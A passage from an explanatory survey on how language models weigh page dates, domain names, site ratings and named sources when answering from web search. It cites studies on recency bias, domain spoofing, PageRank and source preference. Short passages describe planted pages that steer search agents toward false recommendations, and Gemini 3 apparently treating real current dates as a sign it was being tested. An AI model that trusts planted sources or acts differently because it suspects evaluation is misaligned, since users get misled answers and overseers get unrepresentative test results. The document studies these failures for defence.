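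This is less surprising than it sounds, because the researchers made the swap at the first layer of the network, where it is nearly the same as editing the date in the text. They also used only cases (up to 20 per model) in which the model already gave different answers for the two dates. The more informative finding comes from later in the network, where the researchers traced the effect to particular attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another, and tested the same heads on other tasks. In one layer of Llama, the selected heads accounted for 39% of the effect of the evaluation date, 36% of the effect in ordinary date comparisons, and 35% in a task about whether a number passes a threshold. So the model seems to compare a date with a deadline much as it compares any two numbers. The large models can make this comparison, but they usually lack the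 deadline.

### Sorting by date before the model reads

If a model makes little use of dates, software can use them first. A re-ranker is a component that reorders search results before the model reads them. The one that Ahmed and colleagues tested gives each document d a score for a question q:

s(d, q) = 0.5 × cos(d, q) + 0.5 × r(d) + 0.1 × I(d).

Here cos(d, q) is the similarity in meaning between document and question. r(d) rises linearly with the document's year, from 0 for the oldest in the set to 1 for the newest. I(d) is 1 if the text says explicitly that it replaces earlier advice, and 0 otherwise.

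Three invented pages about deference to agencies, from 1984, 2004 and 2024, have similarity scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The 1984 page ranks first by similarity alone. The re-ranker gives the 1984 page 0.45, the 2004 page 0.65, and the 2024 page 0.95 if that page mentions that the old rule no longer applies. If the 1984 page moves to a new website and carries the date 2026, its score rises to 0.95, the 2024 page drops to 0.90, and the outdated page ranks first again.

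In the experiment, each question had one current and two outdated documents. With accurate dates, the re-ranker lowered the rate of wrong answers after retrieval by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points in tests of Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o on medicine and law, but the rates were still 53–61%. Without dates, three of the four rates fell by 1 to 4 points and one rose by about 1 point, changes that could all be due to chance. With incorrect dates, the re-ranker never put the current document first in any field, so it did worse than a plain similarity search. Incorrect dates are a realistic condition because publishers can easily change most dates on their pages.

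The formula is also crude, because going from the oldest date to the newest earns as many points as going from no similarity to perfect similarity. A page with a new date can therefore outrank a much more relevant one. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) puts two conflicting facts in order only if the text gives enough evidence, such as explicit dates, wording about replacement or the sequence of events. If the evidence implies a circular order, it leaves the facts unordered instead of choosing the newer one. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026), which mixes outdated with fabricated evidence, has the model extract an answer from each document and then choose the answer that fits a stated year.

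### When newer looks better

A model can also make the opposite mistake and prefer a page just because it looks new. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, tested this by having seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, rank 100 passages for each of 129 search queries. They then put an invented publication date in front of each passage. The last-place passage got January 1, 2025, and each passage above it got a date one year earlier, so the top one appeared to be from 1926. The models then ranked the passages again.

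The ten top-ranked passages became newer for every model, by an average of 0.8 years for the least affected model and 4.78 years for Llama3-8B. One passage moved 95 ranks. In a second test, four of the models chose between two passages that human judges had found equally relevant. The researchers then dated the passage each model had preferred 1980 and the other 2025. This reversed 9% of Qwen2.5-72B's choices and 25% of Llama3-8B's.

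The first test is weaker evidence than it looks, mainly because the top ten started with the ten oldest dates, so any passage that entered it, for whatever reason, made it newer. If the models had ranked the passages slightly differently the second time, the top would have become newer and the bottom older, which is the pattern the researchers found. A run with the same date on every passage would have measured this instability, but the study didn't include one. The 4.78-year shift is also small compared with the 90 years that would have resulted if a model had ranked only by date and reversed the list. Replacing a single passage in the top ten with one from 48 places further down would produce about the same shift.

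The second test is better, though it has no such control either. Zahran and colleagues found that an irrelevant date changed 6.6% of answers, which gives a rough idea of the noise, although their tasks and most of their models were different. The 25% for Llama3-8B is far above that level, but the 9% for Qwen2.5-72B is not far above it. Choosing the newer of two equally relevant passages is a sensible way to break the tie, but it becomes a mistake when the date outweighs something that matters more.

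All seven models are several generations old, and the larger ones were mostly less affected, so current models may well show less of this bias. The more recent evidence comes from different kinds of tests. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) gave open models two conflicting accounts of a changing risk level, one in words and one in numbers, and asked for a forecast. The models followed timestamps more consistently than they followed notes that one source was unreliable. But the newer account was always correct in the timestamp test, so the result shows that models can use dates, but it doesn't show that they overuse them.

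*Navigating the Shift* (2026) found that, for questions about cars, the pages AI answer engines cited had a median age of 148 to 217 days, depending on the engine, compared with 493 days for Google's results. The comparison covers only pages with a date that the researchers could extract, and the share of such pages varied a lot between engines. It also doesn't show that the language models prefer new pages, because the search systems behind them may have selected the pages.

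### How both mistakes fit together

A model can favour new dates and still follow advice that lapsed years ago, because the two tasks require different information. Ranking passages by age only requires comparing the dates provided. Discounting an old document requires evidence that something has replaced its advice, and that evidence is normally somewhere else. When a model reads a single outdated page, there is no newer page for it to favour.

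Some pages trigger both mistakes at once. Suppose the tenant's search returns a 2022 government page with the current notice period and the solicitor's 2019 article, which is now dated January 2026 because the firm moved to a new website that month. A model that favours new dates will lean towards the article, and if it doesn't check whether the advice still applies, it will repeat the old notice period. A rule such as "prefer the newest source" would make this worse, but a second search for changes to the law since 2019 could solve it. Ahmed and colleagues gave their models no way to search further, so their flip rates don't show how often a web-grounded model would find the change by itself.

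### Pages from after the model's training

A model that reads the web regularly encounters pages newer than anything in its training data. It should not treat their dates as implausible, since the software around the model usually states today's date in the prompt. However, stating the date affects the model less than one might expect.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, compared two ways of finding out what year it is for a model. One is to ask. The other is to have the model continue a phrase such as "In 2025 there" and see whether it chooses "was" or "will". When the researchers named a different year in the prompt, the year that the model stated changed to match in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by its verbs did so in only 1.7%. A model can therefore give today's date correctly and still write about last year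 as if it lay ahead. This might help explain why a date in the prompt had so little effect on how models treated old evidence, though nobody has tested the connection.

Models that work from memory also tend to mistake new things for fakes. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (*HALLMARK*, 2026) asked twelve models to spot invented references in lists of scientific papers. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of the real papers from the main set, nearly all published in 2021–2023, and 76% of those from 2024 and 2025. Eight of the twelve models flagged 60–89% of the newer papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had the most recent training data, flagged only 12% and 7%. These two models may be better at judging what they don't know, or they may have seen those papers in training. Reminding models of their training cutoff reduced the false alarms, but mostly because the models then declined to give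 a verdict.

Even when it could look papers up in three databases, GPT-5.1 flagged 48% of the real papers in the main set, because it tended to flag a paper as soon as one database didn't list it. Databases also take time to add recent papers.

How a model responds to questions about events it doesn't know about depends heavily on how its developer trained it. In *LLMLagBench* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer 99% of questions about events after its training, while Gemma 3 4B, also from Google, refused only 13%.

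Gemini 3 became the best-known case of a model that would not accept the date. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried it without internet access in November 2025, and it accused him of trickery when he told it the year. It accepted the year once it could search. But searching did not always convince the model. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a forum post from February 2026, quotes Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning as it looked up who leads the US Department of War. The model reasoned that search results dated 2026 suggested "alternate reality or satire". On another question, it took the current date in its prompt as a further sign that it was being tested. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post from shortly after the model's release, describes it treating a newsletter about recent events as fiction for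 the same reason.

These are users' reports about one model, and they don't show how often it happened. According to the February post, Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer in the end, after a lot of wasted effort. In the medical tests by Ahmed and colleagues, too, models accepted almost every current document that corrected them, though they had been instructed to accept such corrections. Doubt about new pages would do the most harm when a current page contradicts the model's memory and an outdated one agrees with it. The tenant could be in that position if the law on notice periods changes after the model's training. The flip rate doesn't cover such cases, because it leaves out every question that the model cannot already answer.

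## What does a domain name say about a page?

A domain name shows who controlled a web address when the search tool fetched the page. The holder of the name chooses which server it points to. If a model fetches a page from a housing ministry's domain, the text came from a server the ministry chose, unless someone has broken into the ministry's systems. The domain does not show who wrote the text or whether it is true.

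The right-hand end of a domain name matters because the holder of example.com can put anything to the left of that name. For example, housing.gov.example.com has no connection with any government. Whether the ending itself means anything depends on who can register names under it. Only US government bodies can get a .gov name, and new .edu names go only to accredited US colleges. Anyone can buy a .org name, although many readers associate it with charities. Even the .gov check has failed. In 2019 the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that someone had obtained exeterri.gov by posing as an official of Exeter, Rhode Island.

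An encrypted connection, which browsers long marked with a padlock, shows only that the text came from that domain and that nobody altered it on the way. The site needs a certificate, and for the most common kind the applicant only has to show control of the domain, so a fraudster with a lookalike domain can get one for free. By the end of 2020, according to the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, more than 80% of phishing sites used encrypted connections. Almost all honest sites use them too, so the likelihood ratio for encryption is close to 1.

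### When the name and the publisher come apart

Registering a similar domain name is the cheapest way to exploit a publisher's reputation. In September 2024 the US Justice Department seized 32 domains that it linked to a Russian influence campaign. Some, such as washingtonpost.pm, imitated the domains of news organisations.

Models can confuse similar domain names even when nobody is trying to deceive them. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2023) asked nine models to rate over 7,000 news sites from their domain names alone. Five of the nine attributed aldf.com, the site of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, to the Animal Legal Defense Fund, which uses aldf.org.

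A domain can also change hands when its holder stops paying for it. *The Hairpin*, a women's website, closed in 2018, and its domain later lapsed. *Wired* reported in 2024 that a Serbian entrepreneur had bought the name and filled the site with AI-generated articles. Links from other sites to the old publication now led to his pages, and a rating stored under the name would have carried over too. Rating lists contain dead sites. Yang and Menczer started with 11,520 rated domains and, to remove inactive ones, kept only the 7,523 that were also among the 5.5 million most popular websites.

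An organisation may lose control of part of its domain without noticing if it sets up a subdomain (such as events.example.com) on a rented cloud service, then gives up the service but forgets to remove the subdomain. In 2025 the security company Infoblox reported that a criminal group had taken over abandoned subdomains of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The subdomains' addresses still ended in cdc.gov, so a check of the ending would have passed them. Outsiders can also put material on an official site that is still in use. In 2023 *TechCrunch* reported that scammers had uploaded advertisements for hacking services to the websites of several US state and local governments and universities.

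More often, outsiders publish on a reputable domain with the owner's permission. In 2024 Google introduced a rule against "site reputation abuse", in which a site hosts another company's pages so that they benefit from its search ranking. One of Google's examples was an educational site with payday-loan reviews written by an outside firm. Ordinary pages also mix a site's own content with material from others. Villa, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Prismata*, sampled over 90,000 pieces of content that the sites' developers had not written, such as reviews, sellers' listings and advertisements, on more than 1,500 of the most visited sites. Headings and labels in the page's code usually showed where such content began. A model that receives only extracted text may not get all of those labels, and the domain can't replace them because it is the same for the whole page.

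### Ratings for whole sites

A model could look up a domain's rating instead of guessing its quality from its name. These ratings come from links, human experts or other models, and they measure different things.

The best-known link-based measure is PageRank, which Google's founders developed to rank search results. A page p gets a high score if pages with high scores link to it:

PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(q)/L(q).

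The sum covers every page q that links to p. L(q) is the number of links on q, N is the number of pages, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. A page with a score of 0.004 and 20 links adds 0.85 × 0.004/20 = 0.00017 to the score of each page it links to. The same calculation works for whole domains. It ignores the pages' content, so a link in an article that debunks a site counts as much as a link in one that recommends it.

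Links can also be manufactured. Williams and Carley (2023) found evidence that a network of low-quality websites had generated millions of links to Kremlin-linked sites posing as think tanks. Google seemed to be penalising those sites in its results, but a model that relied on a raw link count would lack that protection. According to *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* (2024), some kinds of search manipulation are particularly common among known misinformation sites.

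Expert ratings measure journalistic practice. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, awards up to 100 points across nine criteria. *Credibility and Transparency of News Sources* (Aker, Kevin and Bontcheva, 2019) lists the criteria and their weights. The largest, worth 22 points, is not repeatedly publishing false content. Others include correcting errors (12.5), avoiding deceptive headlines (10) and disclosing ownership and financing (7.5). A site needs 60 points to pass, so in principle one that repeatedly published falsehoods could still pass with 78 if it met the other eight criteria.

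Raters generally agree on which sites are better, but some score more strictly than others. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compares six sets of expert ratings, including those of NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC). The rank correlation between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.90, where 1 means that two raters put the sites in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. But if a score below 0.60 counts as failing, 80% of the sites rated by one group of fact-checkers fail, compared with 29% of those rated by the company Ad Fontes Media. Part of this gap arises because the two sets cover different sites. The same site can also get very different scores, as when MBFC gave the news site Common Dreams 0.75 and the fact-checkers gave it 0.03.

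Lin and colleagues combined the ratings into a single score for each of the 11,520 domains, the same list Yang and Menczer used. They excluded a dozen sites from their analysis, including YouTube, Medium and WordPress, because people don't usually consider them news sites. Ratings of this kind are therefore least useful for platforms where anyone can publish. They wouldn't help the tenant much either, because neither the solicitor's firm nor the housing ministry is a news site.

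The table shows how closely the different ratings agree.

| Comparison | News sites | Rank correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert ratings with each other | Varies by pair | 0.32–0.90 | Lin and colleagues |
| Models with each other | 3,077 | 0.79 on average | Yang and Menczer |
| Models with experts | 3,077 | 0.50 on average | Yang and Menczer |
| PageRank with NewsGuard | 673 | 0.45 | Aker and colleagues |
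| Number of links from government sites with NewsGuard | 673 | 0.66 | Aker and colleagues |

The last two rows suggest that who links to a site matters more than how prominent the site is overall. *Domain-Level Detection and Disruption of Disinformation* (2022) found similar evidence in a network of 7,831 sites, where disinformation sites often linked to each other but ordinary sites rarely linked to them. A classifier that used only the links between sites was 95% accurate. An attacker can build a hundred sites that link to each other, but can't easily get a ministry to link to them. However, the study sorted sites into just two groups, which is easier than grading the many sites in between.

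Models' ratings agree with each other much more than with experts' ratings. The models probably learned from similar training data, so a second model's rating adds little independent evidence. Yang and Menczer also found that the models' ratings of US sites had a liberal bias compared with the experts'. Larger models more often declined to rate unfamiliar sites, which is useful if the surrounding software can handle a missing rating.

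*CrediBench* (2025) reports a weaker result for ratings based on names. GPT-5-mini rated sites from the same expert list on a scale from 0 to 1, and was off by 0.162 on average, compared with 0.167 if every site had been given the average rating. This is consistent with the correlation of 0.50, because a model can put sites in roughly the right order and still score them too high or too low. But a filter that drops every site below a fixed score needs the scores themselves to be accurate.

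Showing a model the site's homepage instead of just the name gives mixed results. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, gave three models the text of 2,302 news homepages. The models recognised 85–97% of the sites NewsGuard considered unreliable, but GPT-4o mini also labelled 33% of the reliable sites unreliable, and all three models made this mistake more often with right-leaning sites. Two models often gave "local news" as a reason to trust a site, which a fake local newspaper could exploit.

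Written standards may help in judging source quality. In *NewsBench* (2026), an AI judge that followed experts' standards scored 0.75 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the experts' labels. When the researchers refined the guidelines, agreement among the experts also rose, from 0.74 to 0.82 on a different scale.

### From the site to a single article

A model that reads the web needs to know whether a particular page is right, and even a good site can publish a bad one. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that site ratings treat everything on a site as equally good, which is rarely if ever true. Sites with low ratings often republish accurate stories from news agencies. *Classification of worldwide news articles by perceived quality, 2018-2024* (2025) says that rating individual articles is preferable but difficult to do by hand for tens of thousands of them.

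The inference works better in the other direction, from many articles to the site. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, collected 25,141 articles from 300 sites, about 84 per site, and had a model check each against Google search results. Another program then predicted MBFC's rating of the site's factual accuracy from the share of articles that were factual, mixed or misleading, without seeing the site's name. It chose the right one of five levels for 90% of sites. This rose to 95% when recent articles counted for more, with a weight of

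1 / (year of the site's newest article − year of this article + 1).

An article from the same year as the newest article has a weight of 1, one from the year before has 1/2, and so on. The gain is only five fewer errors, but it suggests that a site's rating can go out of date as the site's standards change.

A site's rating may predict the accuracy of a single article less well than these results suggest. Suppose 95% of the articles on a highly rated site are accurate, compared with 75% on a poorly rated one. With 84 articles from each, you could easily tell the sites apart. But the odds that a single article is accurate are 19:1 on the highly rated site and still 3:1 on the poorly rated one. A model that rejected everything from the poorly rated site would mostly reject accurate articles.

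The closest thing to a direct test is *Monant Medical Misinformation Dataset* (2022), which used software to match medical articles to claims that fact-checkers had examined. An article counted as false if it supported a false claim or denied a true one. Of the matches that involved reliable sources, 17% came out false, 20% true, and the rest unknown. Among matches with a verdict, the reliable sources were wrong almost half the time. This greatly overstates their usual error rate, because fact-checkers pick doubtful claims and the software sometimes misclassifies an article's stance. Still, a good site rating seems to offer limited protection on disputed claims, which are the ones for which someone might check the rating.

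### AuthorityBench

*AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, March 2026) tested whether models can recognise authoritative sources. It measured authority mainly by PageRank, on a scale from 0 to 9, for 10,000 domains. Five open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters scored domains one at a time, in pairs or in lists. Qwen3-32B produced the best ranking when it scored domains in pairs, with a correlation of 0.75 with PageRank. Scoring ten domains in one list took much less compute and gave a correlation of 0.74.

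These figures probably overstate how well the models would rank ordinary search results. Each list of ten contained one domain from every PageRank level, whereas most of the 10,000 domains have low scores. Qwen3-32B picked the domain with the higher PageRank about 99% of the time when two domains were at least five levels apart, but only 37% of the time when they were no more than two levels apart. The second figure is worse than guessing, so some other feature of the names must have skewed its choices.

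Adding text from the web page made judgements of lists worse, lowering Qwen3-32B's correlation from 0.74 to 0.63 and Llama-3-8B's from 0.66 to 0.27. According to the paper's abstract, page text consistently made judgements worse, but it made little difference when the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models judged one domain at a time, and it raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on close pairs from 37% to 73%. Page text seems to help when the domain names don't settle the answer, and to hurt when a model has to compare ten long extracts at once.

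The researchers' own figures suggest that PageRank is not a good standard for reliability. The table compares the average PageRank of three kinds of site with the scores that models gave the sites one at a time.

| | Government (378 sites) | Education (160) | Social media (34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PageRank | 5.68 | 5.64 | 6.00 |
| Qwen3-14B, name only | 8.97 | 8.84 | 8.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, name only | 8.71 | 8.03 | 7.53 |
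| Llama-3.1-8B, name and page text | 8.09 | 7.74 | 5.79 |

PageRank gives social media platforms slightly more authority than governments. Both models ranked governments higher, which is surely an improvement, although it lowers their correlation with PageRank. Yao and colleagues say the models overrated social media, because they scored it above its PageRank. But the models' scores exceeded PageRank by even more for government sites, and in that case the researchers consider the models right and PageRank wrong. A local education department may have few incoming links and still be the definitive source on its own rules. This reading of both results is sensible, but it relies on a standard other than PageRank.

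Some of the PageRank scores also look wrong. The dataset gives spotify.com a score of 0, although a huge number of sites link to it. The paper describes the scores as Google's, but its footnote refers to Open PageRank. According to Lin and colleagues, that service recreates the scores from open data because Google stopped publishing them in 2016. A score of 0 may mean that data were missing.

The researchers' second experiment is more useful, because it measured whether answers were correct. They wrote 120 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as medicine and current affairs, and collected ten web pages for each. A model scored the pages' addresses for authority without seeing the text, and then answered from only the one, three or five highest-scoring pages. With all ten pages, the five models got 51–58% of the questions right, close to guessing. The authority filter raised accuracy in every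 case, by 6 to 18 percentage points. Qwen3-14B did best, improving from 70 correct answers to 92 when it read only the top page. Selecting pages by relevance to the question often gave worse results than using all ten.

The models could already see each page's address when they answered from all ten pages. They seem to have been able to tell which sources deserved more trust, but to have made full use of that ability only when a separate step required it. The shorter input may also have helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the relevance filter shortened the input just as much.

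The test conditions favoured the filter. The researchers chose subjects on which less authoritative sites are prone to mislead, and deliberately mixed pages with high and low PageRank. They did not test pages that an attacker had placed on a respected domain. The filter also used the models' own scores, so its success is weak evidence about whether link authority helps. A filter based on PageRank itself would have shown this, but the researchers didn't report one.

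### Leaving the page to judge it

Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew, education researchers at Stanford, watched ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate unfamiliar websites. The historians and students tended to stay on the site, where official-looking logos and domain names often misled them. The fact-checkers quickly opened new tabs to see what other sources said about the site, a method known as lateral reading. They reached better-founded conclusions in much less time.

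In one task, participants compared the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main US professional body for paediatricians, with the American College of Pediatricians, a much smaller group that split from it over adoption by same-sex couples. Both have professional-looking sites and genuine .org addresses, so readers could not learn anything about the difference between the groups from their domains. All the fact-checkers considered the Academy more reliable, but more than half of the students preferred the College.

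*CrediBench* offers a rough comparison for software. Its text models judged a site by its text, and its link models judged it by its links with other sites. The table shows the average error on the expert ratings and the accuracy on a separate task, sorting sites into reliable and unreliable. Most of the labels for that second task came from lists of phishing sites. The figures are for December 2024, with the same kind of link model throughout.

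| Evidence | Average error | Sorting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer for every site | 0.167 | 53% |
| GPT-5-mini, name only | 0.162 | 53% |
| GPT-5-mini, name and web search | 0.158 | 54% |
| Site's own text | 0.118 | 61–73%, depending on the text model |
| Links | 0.128 | 69% |
| Text and links | 0.111–0.115 | 83–84% |

For news sites, the text alone did slightly better than the links, so a site's own words have some value. Combining the two was clearly better than using either alone for sorting reliable from unreliable sites. The link patterns changed quickly, though. A model trained on the links from October 2024 classified 73% of sites correctly that month but only 48% in November.

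Letting GPT-5-mini search the web, which is closer to what the fact-checkers did, barely improved its ratings. It did give the model enough information to rate more sites, and refusals fell from between 20% and 40% of sites to about 5%. The fact-checkers may have done better because they knew which sources to consult and which results to skip. That skill matters even more when an attacker has also planted the pages a reader would use to check a source. In the tests by Chen, Ren and colleagues described earlier, false recommendations succeeded more often when the planted pages cited each other. For the tenant, a link to the solicitor's article from the housing ministry's site would be better evidence than praise from three unfamiliar blogs, though the ministry may have added the link before the law changed.

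## Which sources do models prefer, and how firmly?

A model may rate the housing ministry above an unknown blog but not act on that rating when the two disagree, as seemed to happen in the authority tests by Yao and colleagues. Other researchers have measured source preference, a model's tendency to favour the same content when it carries one source's name rather than another's.

### Convincing text without a source

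Early research on this question left the source out. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave five models disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. Each question came with two real web passages, one supporting "yes" and one supporting "no". A passage's win rate was the share of these pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it.

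The researchers then edited the passages and found that the win rate depended mostly on how relevant a passage was to the question. It rose substantially when they added a first sentence stating only that the text was about the question. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had no effect or lowered it, although people tend to find such text more credible.

These results provide little evidence about the models' trust in publishers, because the models saw no web addresses or publication dates and were told to answer only from the text. Later researchers instead kept the text the same and changed the source.

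### An order of trust among invented sources

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models with 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about people, places, products and organisations. These were all invented, so the models couldn't use prior knowledge. The two versions in each pair were equally plausible and differed in one detail, such as a date of birth or a budget. The model saw both versions as small tables and had to choose answer A or answer B.

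The sources were invented too. The researchers made up government agencies, local newspapers, private individuals and social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505. They first recorded how probable the model considered answer A without any sources, then attached a source to each table and asked again:

source preference = P(A | sources attached) − P(A | no sources).

If the probability that a model picks A rises from 50% to 65% when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user, the score is 15 points in favour of the agency. Subtracting the original probability removes the effect of any preference for one of the answers regardless of source. The researchers also showed every pair in both orders, because many models are more likely to pick whichever option comes first.

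All 13 models preferred a fact with any named source to a fact marked "No source available". The combined ranking of source types put government first, then newspapers, with private individuals and social media users at the bottom. Eleven of the 13 models ranked government and newspapers above both kinds of individual. Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers. Academic titles, age and gender made little difference.

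This ranking seems fairly stable. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", 11 models still produced the same order. Most models rarely chose that option, although they had too little information to answer. However, the ranking compares only types of source, since an invented newspaper has no record of accuracy. The test also can't show whether the preferences lead to better answers, because neither version of an invented fact is true.

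### Saying it twice

The models' preference for government sources was easy to overturn. Schuster and colleagues compared one government table with social media tables that gave the opposite answer, and varied how that answer appeared.

| Social media answer | Average change in score | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 points | Social media, in all models |
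| One table that names both users | 6.2 points | Government |
| Two identical tables from one user | 30.0 points | Social media, in all models |

How often a claim appeared mattered much more than how many people made it. Two users sharing a table had little effect, but one user posting the same table twice reversed the ranking.

Even two independent social media users should not usually outweigh a good official source. Suppose a government agency is right 95% of the time and each user is right 60% of the time. The agency's support multiplies the odds of its answer by 95/5 = 19, and each independent user multiplies the odds of the other answer by 60/40 = 1.5. With two users, the odds favour the agency by 19 to 2.25, or about 8:1. If both posts come from the same user, the second adds no evidence and the odds are about 13:1.

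Chen, Ren and colleagues, however, found that repeating one source did not make the attacks described earlier more successful. Their models were newer and could search further before answering, while those of Schuster and colleagues had to pick a letter immediately, without reasoning. Repetition may therefore be less of a problem for current search agents than the table suggests.

Telling the models to assess credibility and to ignore simple repetition helped, but in most cases it didn't restore the original ranking. The researchers had more success with fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. They trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, to answer as the original did when no table was repeated. The training minimised

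0.2 × D(original, tuned without repetition) + 0.8 × D(original, tuned with repetition),

where D measures how far the tuned model's answer probabilities are from the original's on the version without repetition. The first term preserves the model's ordinary preferences, and the second makes it ignore the extra copy.

The training examples used newspapers and private individuals as sources, and the test used government and social media. The tuned model was also prompted to consider credibility during the test, so the changes can't be attributed to training alone. When a fact from a government agency conflicted with a repeated fact from no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.55 points. The preference for government without repetition fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points, so the model kept 72.5% of it. When the competing source was social media, the effect of repetition fell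 by 78.3%, and the preference for government rose from 3.4 to 9.1 points.

This is a good result for one small model, but the method preserves the original model's preferences, including any wrong ones. In a real collection, removing duplicate pages would be a simpler way to solve part of the problem, though it wouldn't help when an attacker rewrites the same claim for several sites.

### Knowing which source is better

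Schuster and colleagues also asked the models which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was significantly stronger than the one the model had shown when choosing between facts, and in 38 it was weaker. A model's stated preference for a source is therefore an unreliable guide to how it will use that source.

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, found a wider gap. Their test of media literacy, published in August 2025, uses invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters. GPT-4o wrote documents about them in the style of seven sources: Encyclopaedia Britannica, the New York Times, Wikipedia, Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, a fan fiction site and rambling texts of unknown origin. Each document carried the matching web address or the label "unknown", and the prompt told the model to disregard untrustworthy sources. There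 were three tasks:

- **Ignoring dubious sources.** The only document with an answer comes from 4chan, fan fiction or an unknown source. The model should say that it doesn't know.
- **Resolving contradictions.** A good source and a poor one give slightly different figures. The model should give the good source's figure.
- **Active filtering.** The model writes a factual summary from a good source and a poor one. It should leave out whatever only the poor source says.

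The table gives average error rates across the sources or pairs of sources in each task. GPT-4o is the only one of the four models that doesn't reason at length before answering.

| Model | Ignoring dubious sources | Resolving contradictions | Active filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 20.3% | 40.8% |
| o4-mini | 97.4% | 3.5% | 41.7% |
| o3 | 99.7% | 5.4% | 54.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.8% | 9.3% | 23.2% |

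All the models could identify the better sources when the researchers asked about source quality separately. When a better source gave a competing answer, the models mostly favoured it. When only a poor source gave an answer, GPT-4o, o4-mini and o3 nearly always repeated that answer, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so about half the time. This is worrying for web search because an attacker can choose a question that no good page answers.

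Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude that reasoning models do much better on all three tasks. The table supports this clearly only for contradictions. On the first task, o3 and o4-mini did as badly as GPT-4o, and on the third, o3 did worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than GPT-4o on all three tasks, but it tended to answer "I don't know" more often, which the first task rewards.

The third task is also rather strict, because it counts any use of Reddit as an error, and people on Reddit are often right. Without the Reddit pairs, Gemini's error rate falls to about 10%, though o3's is still 48%. In one case, Gemini reasoned that a fan fiction story was not a factual source but still named a grant programme from the story in its summary.

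The models had the same relative strengths on real news articles. All of them are now several generations old, so their error rates aren't reliable estimates for current models.

Newer models still sometimes notice a problem with a source and endorse it anyway. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on workplace conversations in which four sources gave different estimates. One source supported its figure with a statistically impossible margin of error. When Opus 4.5 reviewed one such claim, about customer retention, by itself, it found the flaw every time. In the full conversation, it questioned the statistic in only 15% of its reasoning traces, and it still endorsed the source in 65% of those.

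The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the models were asked to check the statistics only in the separate review. Under the review prompt, they also criticised every valid claim. But asking for the check during the conversation didn't solve the problem. When it made models trust the impossible statistics less, it usually made them trust valid ones less too.

### Names, web addresses and handles

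A source can appear under a brand name, a web address or a social media handle, and a model needs to recognise that these refer to the same source. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 12 models, using real news outlets, academic publications and online shops. The models chose between two items with the same meaning but different source labels. For example, they were asked to pick the news story with higher journalistic standards.

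The larger models had strong preferences and largely agreed with each other. They ranked sources similarly whether a source appeared under its name, web address or handle, as long as the forms looked alike. When the forms looked different, a model could fail to recognize the source. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% under its real handle, @apfactcheck.

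In that case a good source lost the benefit of its reputation. Khan and colleagues warn that impersonators could exploit the same weakness. A model that recognises a publisher by how its name looks may also trust a similar name, such as the fake washingtonpost.pm. The researchers didn't test fake addresses or handles, so the size of this risk is unknown. It would be safer to identify each organisation using a database of verified domains.

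Some other cues seem to matter less. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, gave models images of news articles. An outlet's name, logo or domain could outweigh signs of poor sourcing in the text, but a named author or the page layout could not. These results overstate how far reputation displaces evidence, because the main question was whether the image showed a credible news *source*, which can reasonably be judged mostly from the outlet's name.

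Khan and colleagues also ran a more realistic test with 3,855 news events from AllSides, a site that presents left-wing, centrist and right-wing coverage of each story. For each event, the model chose between one article of each kind. Most models favoured left-wing and centrist outlets, and hiding the outlets' names weakened this tendency. When the researchers swapped the labels, models chose articles from right-wing outlets much more often under the names of left-wing ones, so the apparent preference for an article's politics was partly a preference for its publisher.

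Instructing the models not to favour any source had little effect, and sometimes strengthened their preferences. But in another test, where models chose between sellers on Amazon, a prompt could change which criteria they used. GPT-4.1-Nano picked the cheapest seller 48% of the time by default and 70% when told to prioritise price. It seems easier to get a model to apply a given criterion than to ignore one it already uses.

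### Worse items from favoured sites

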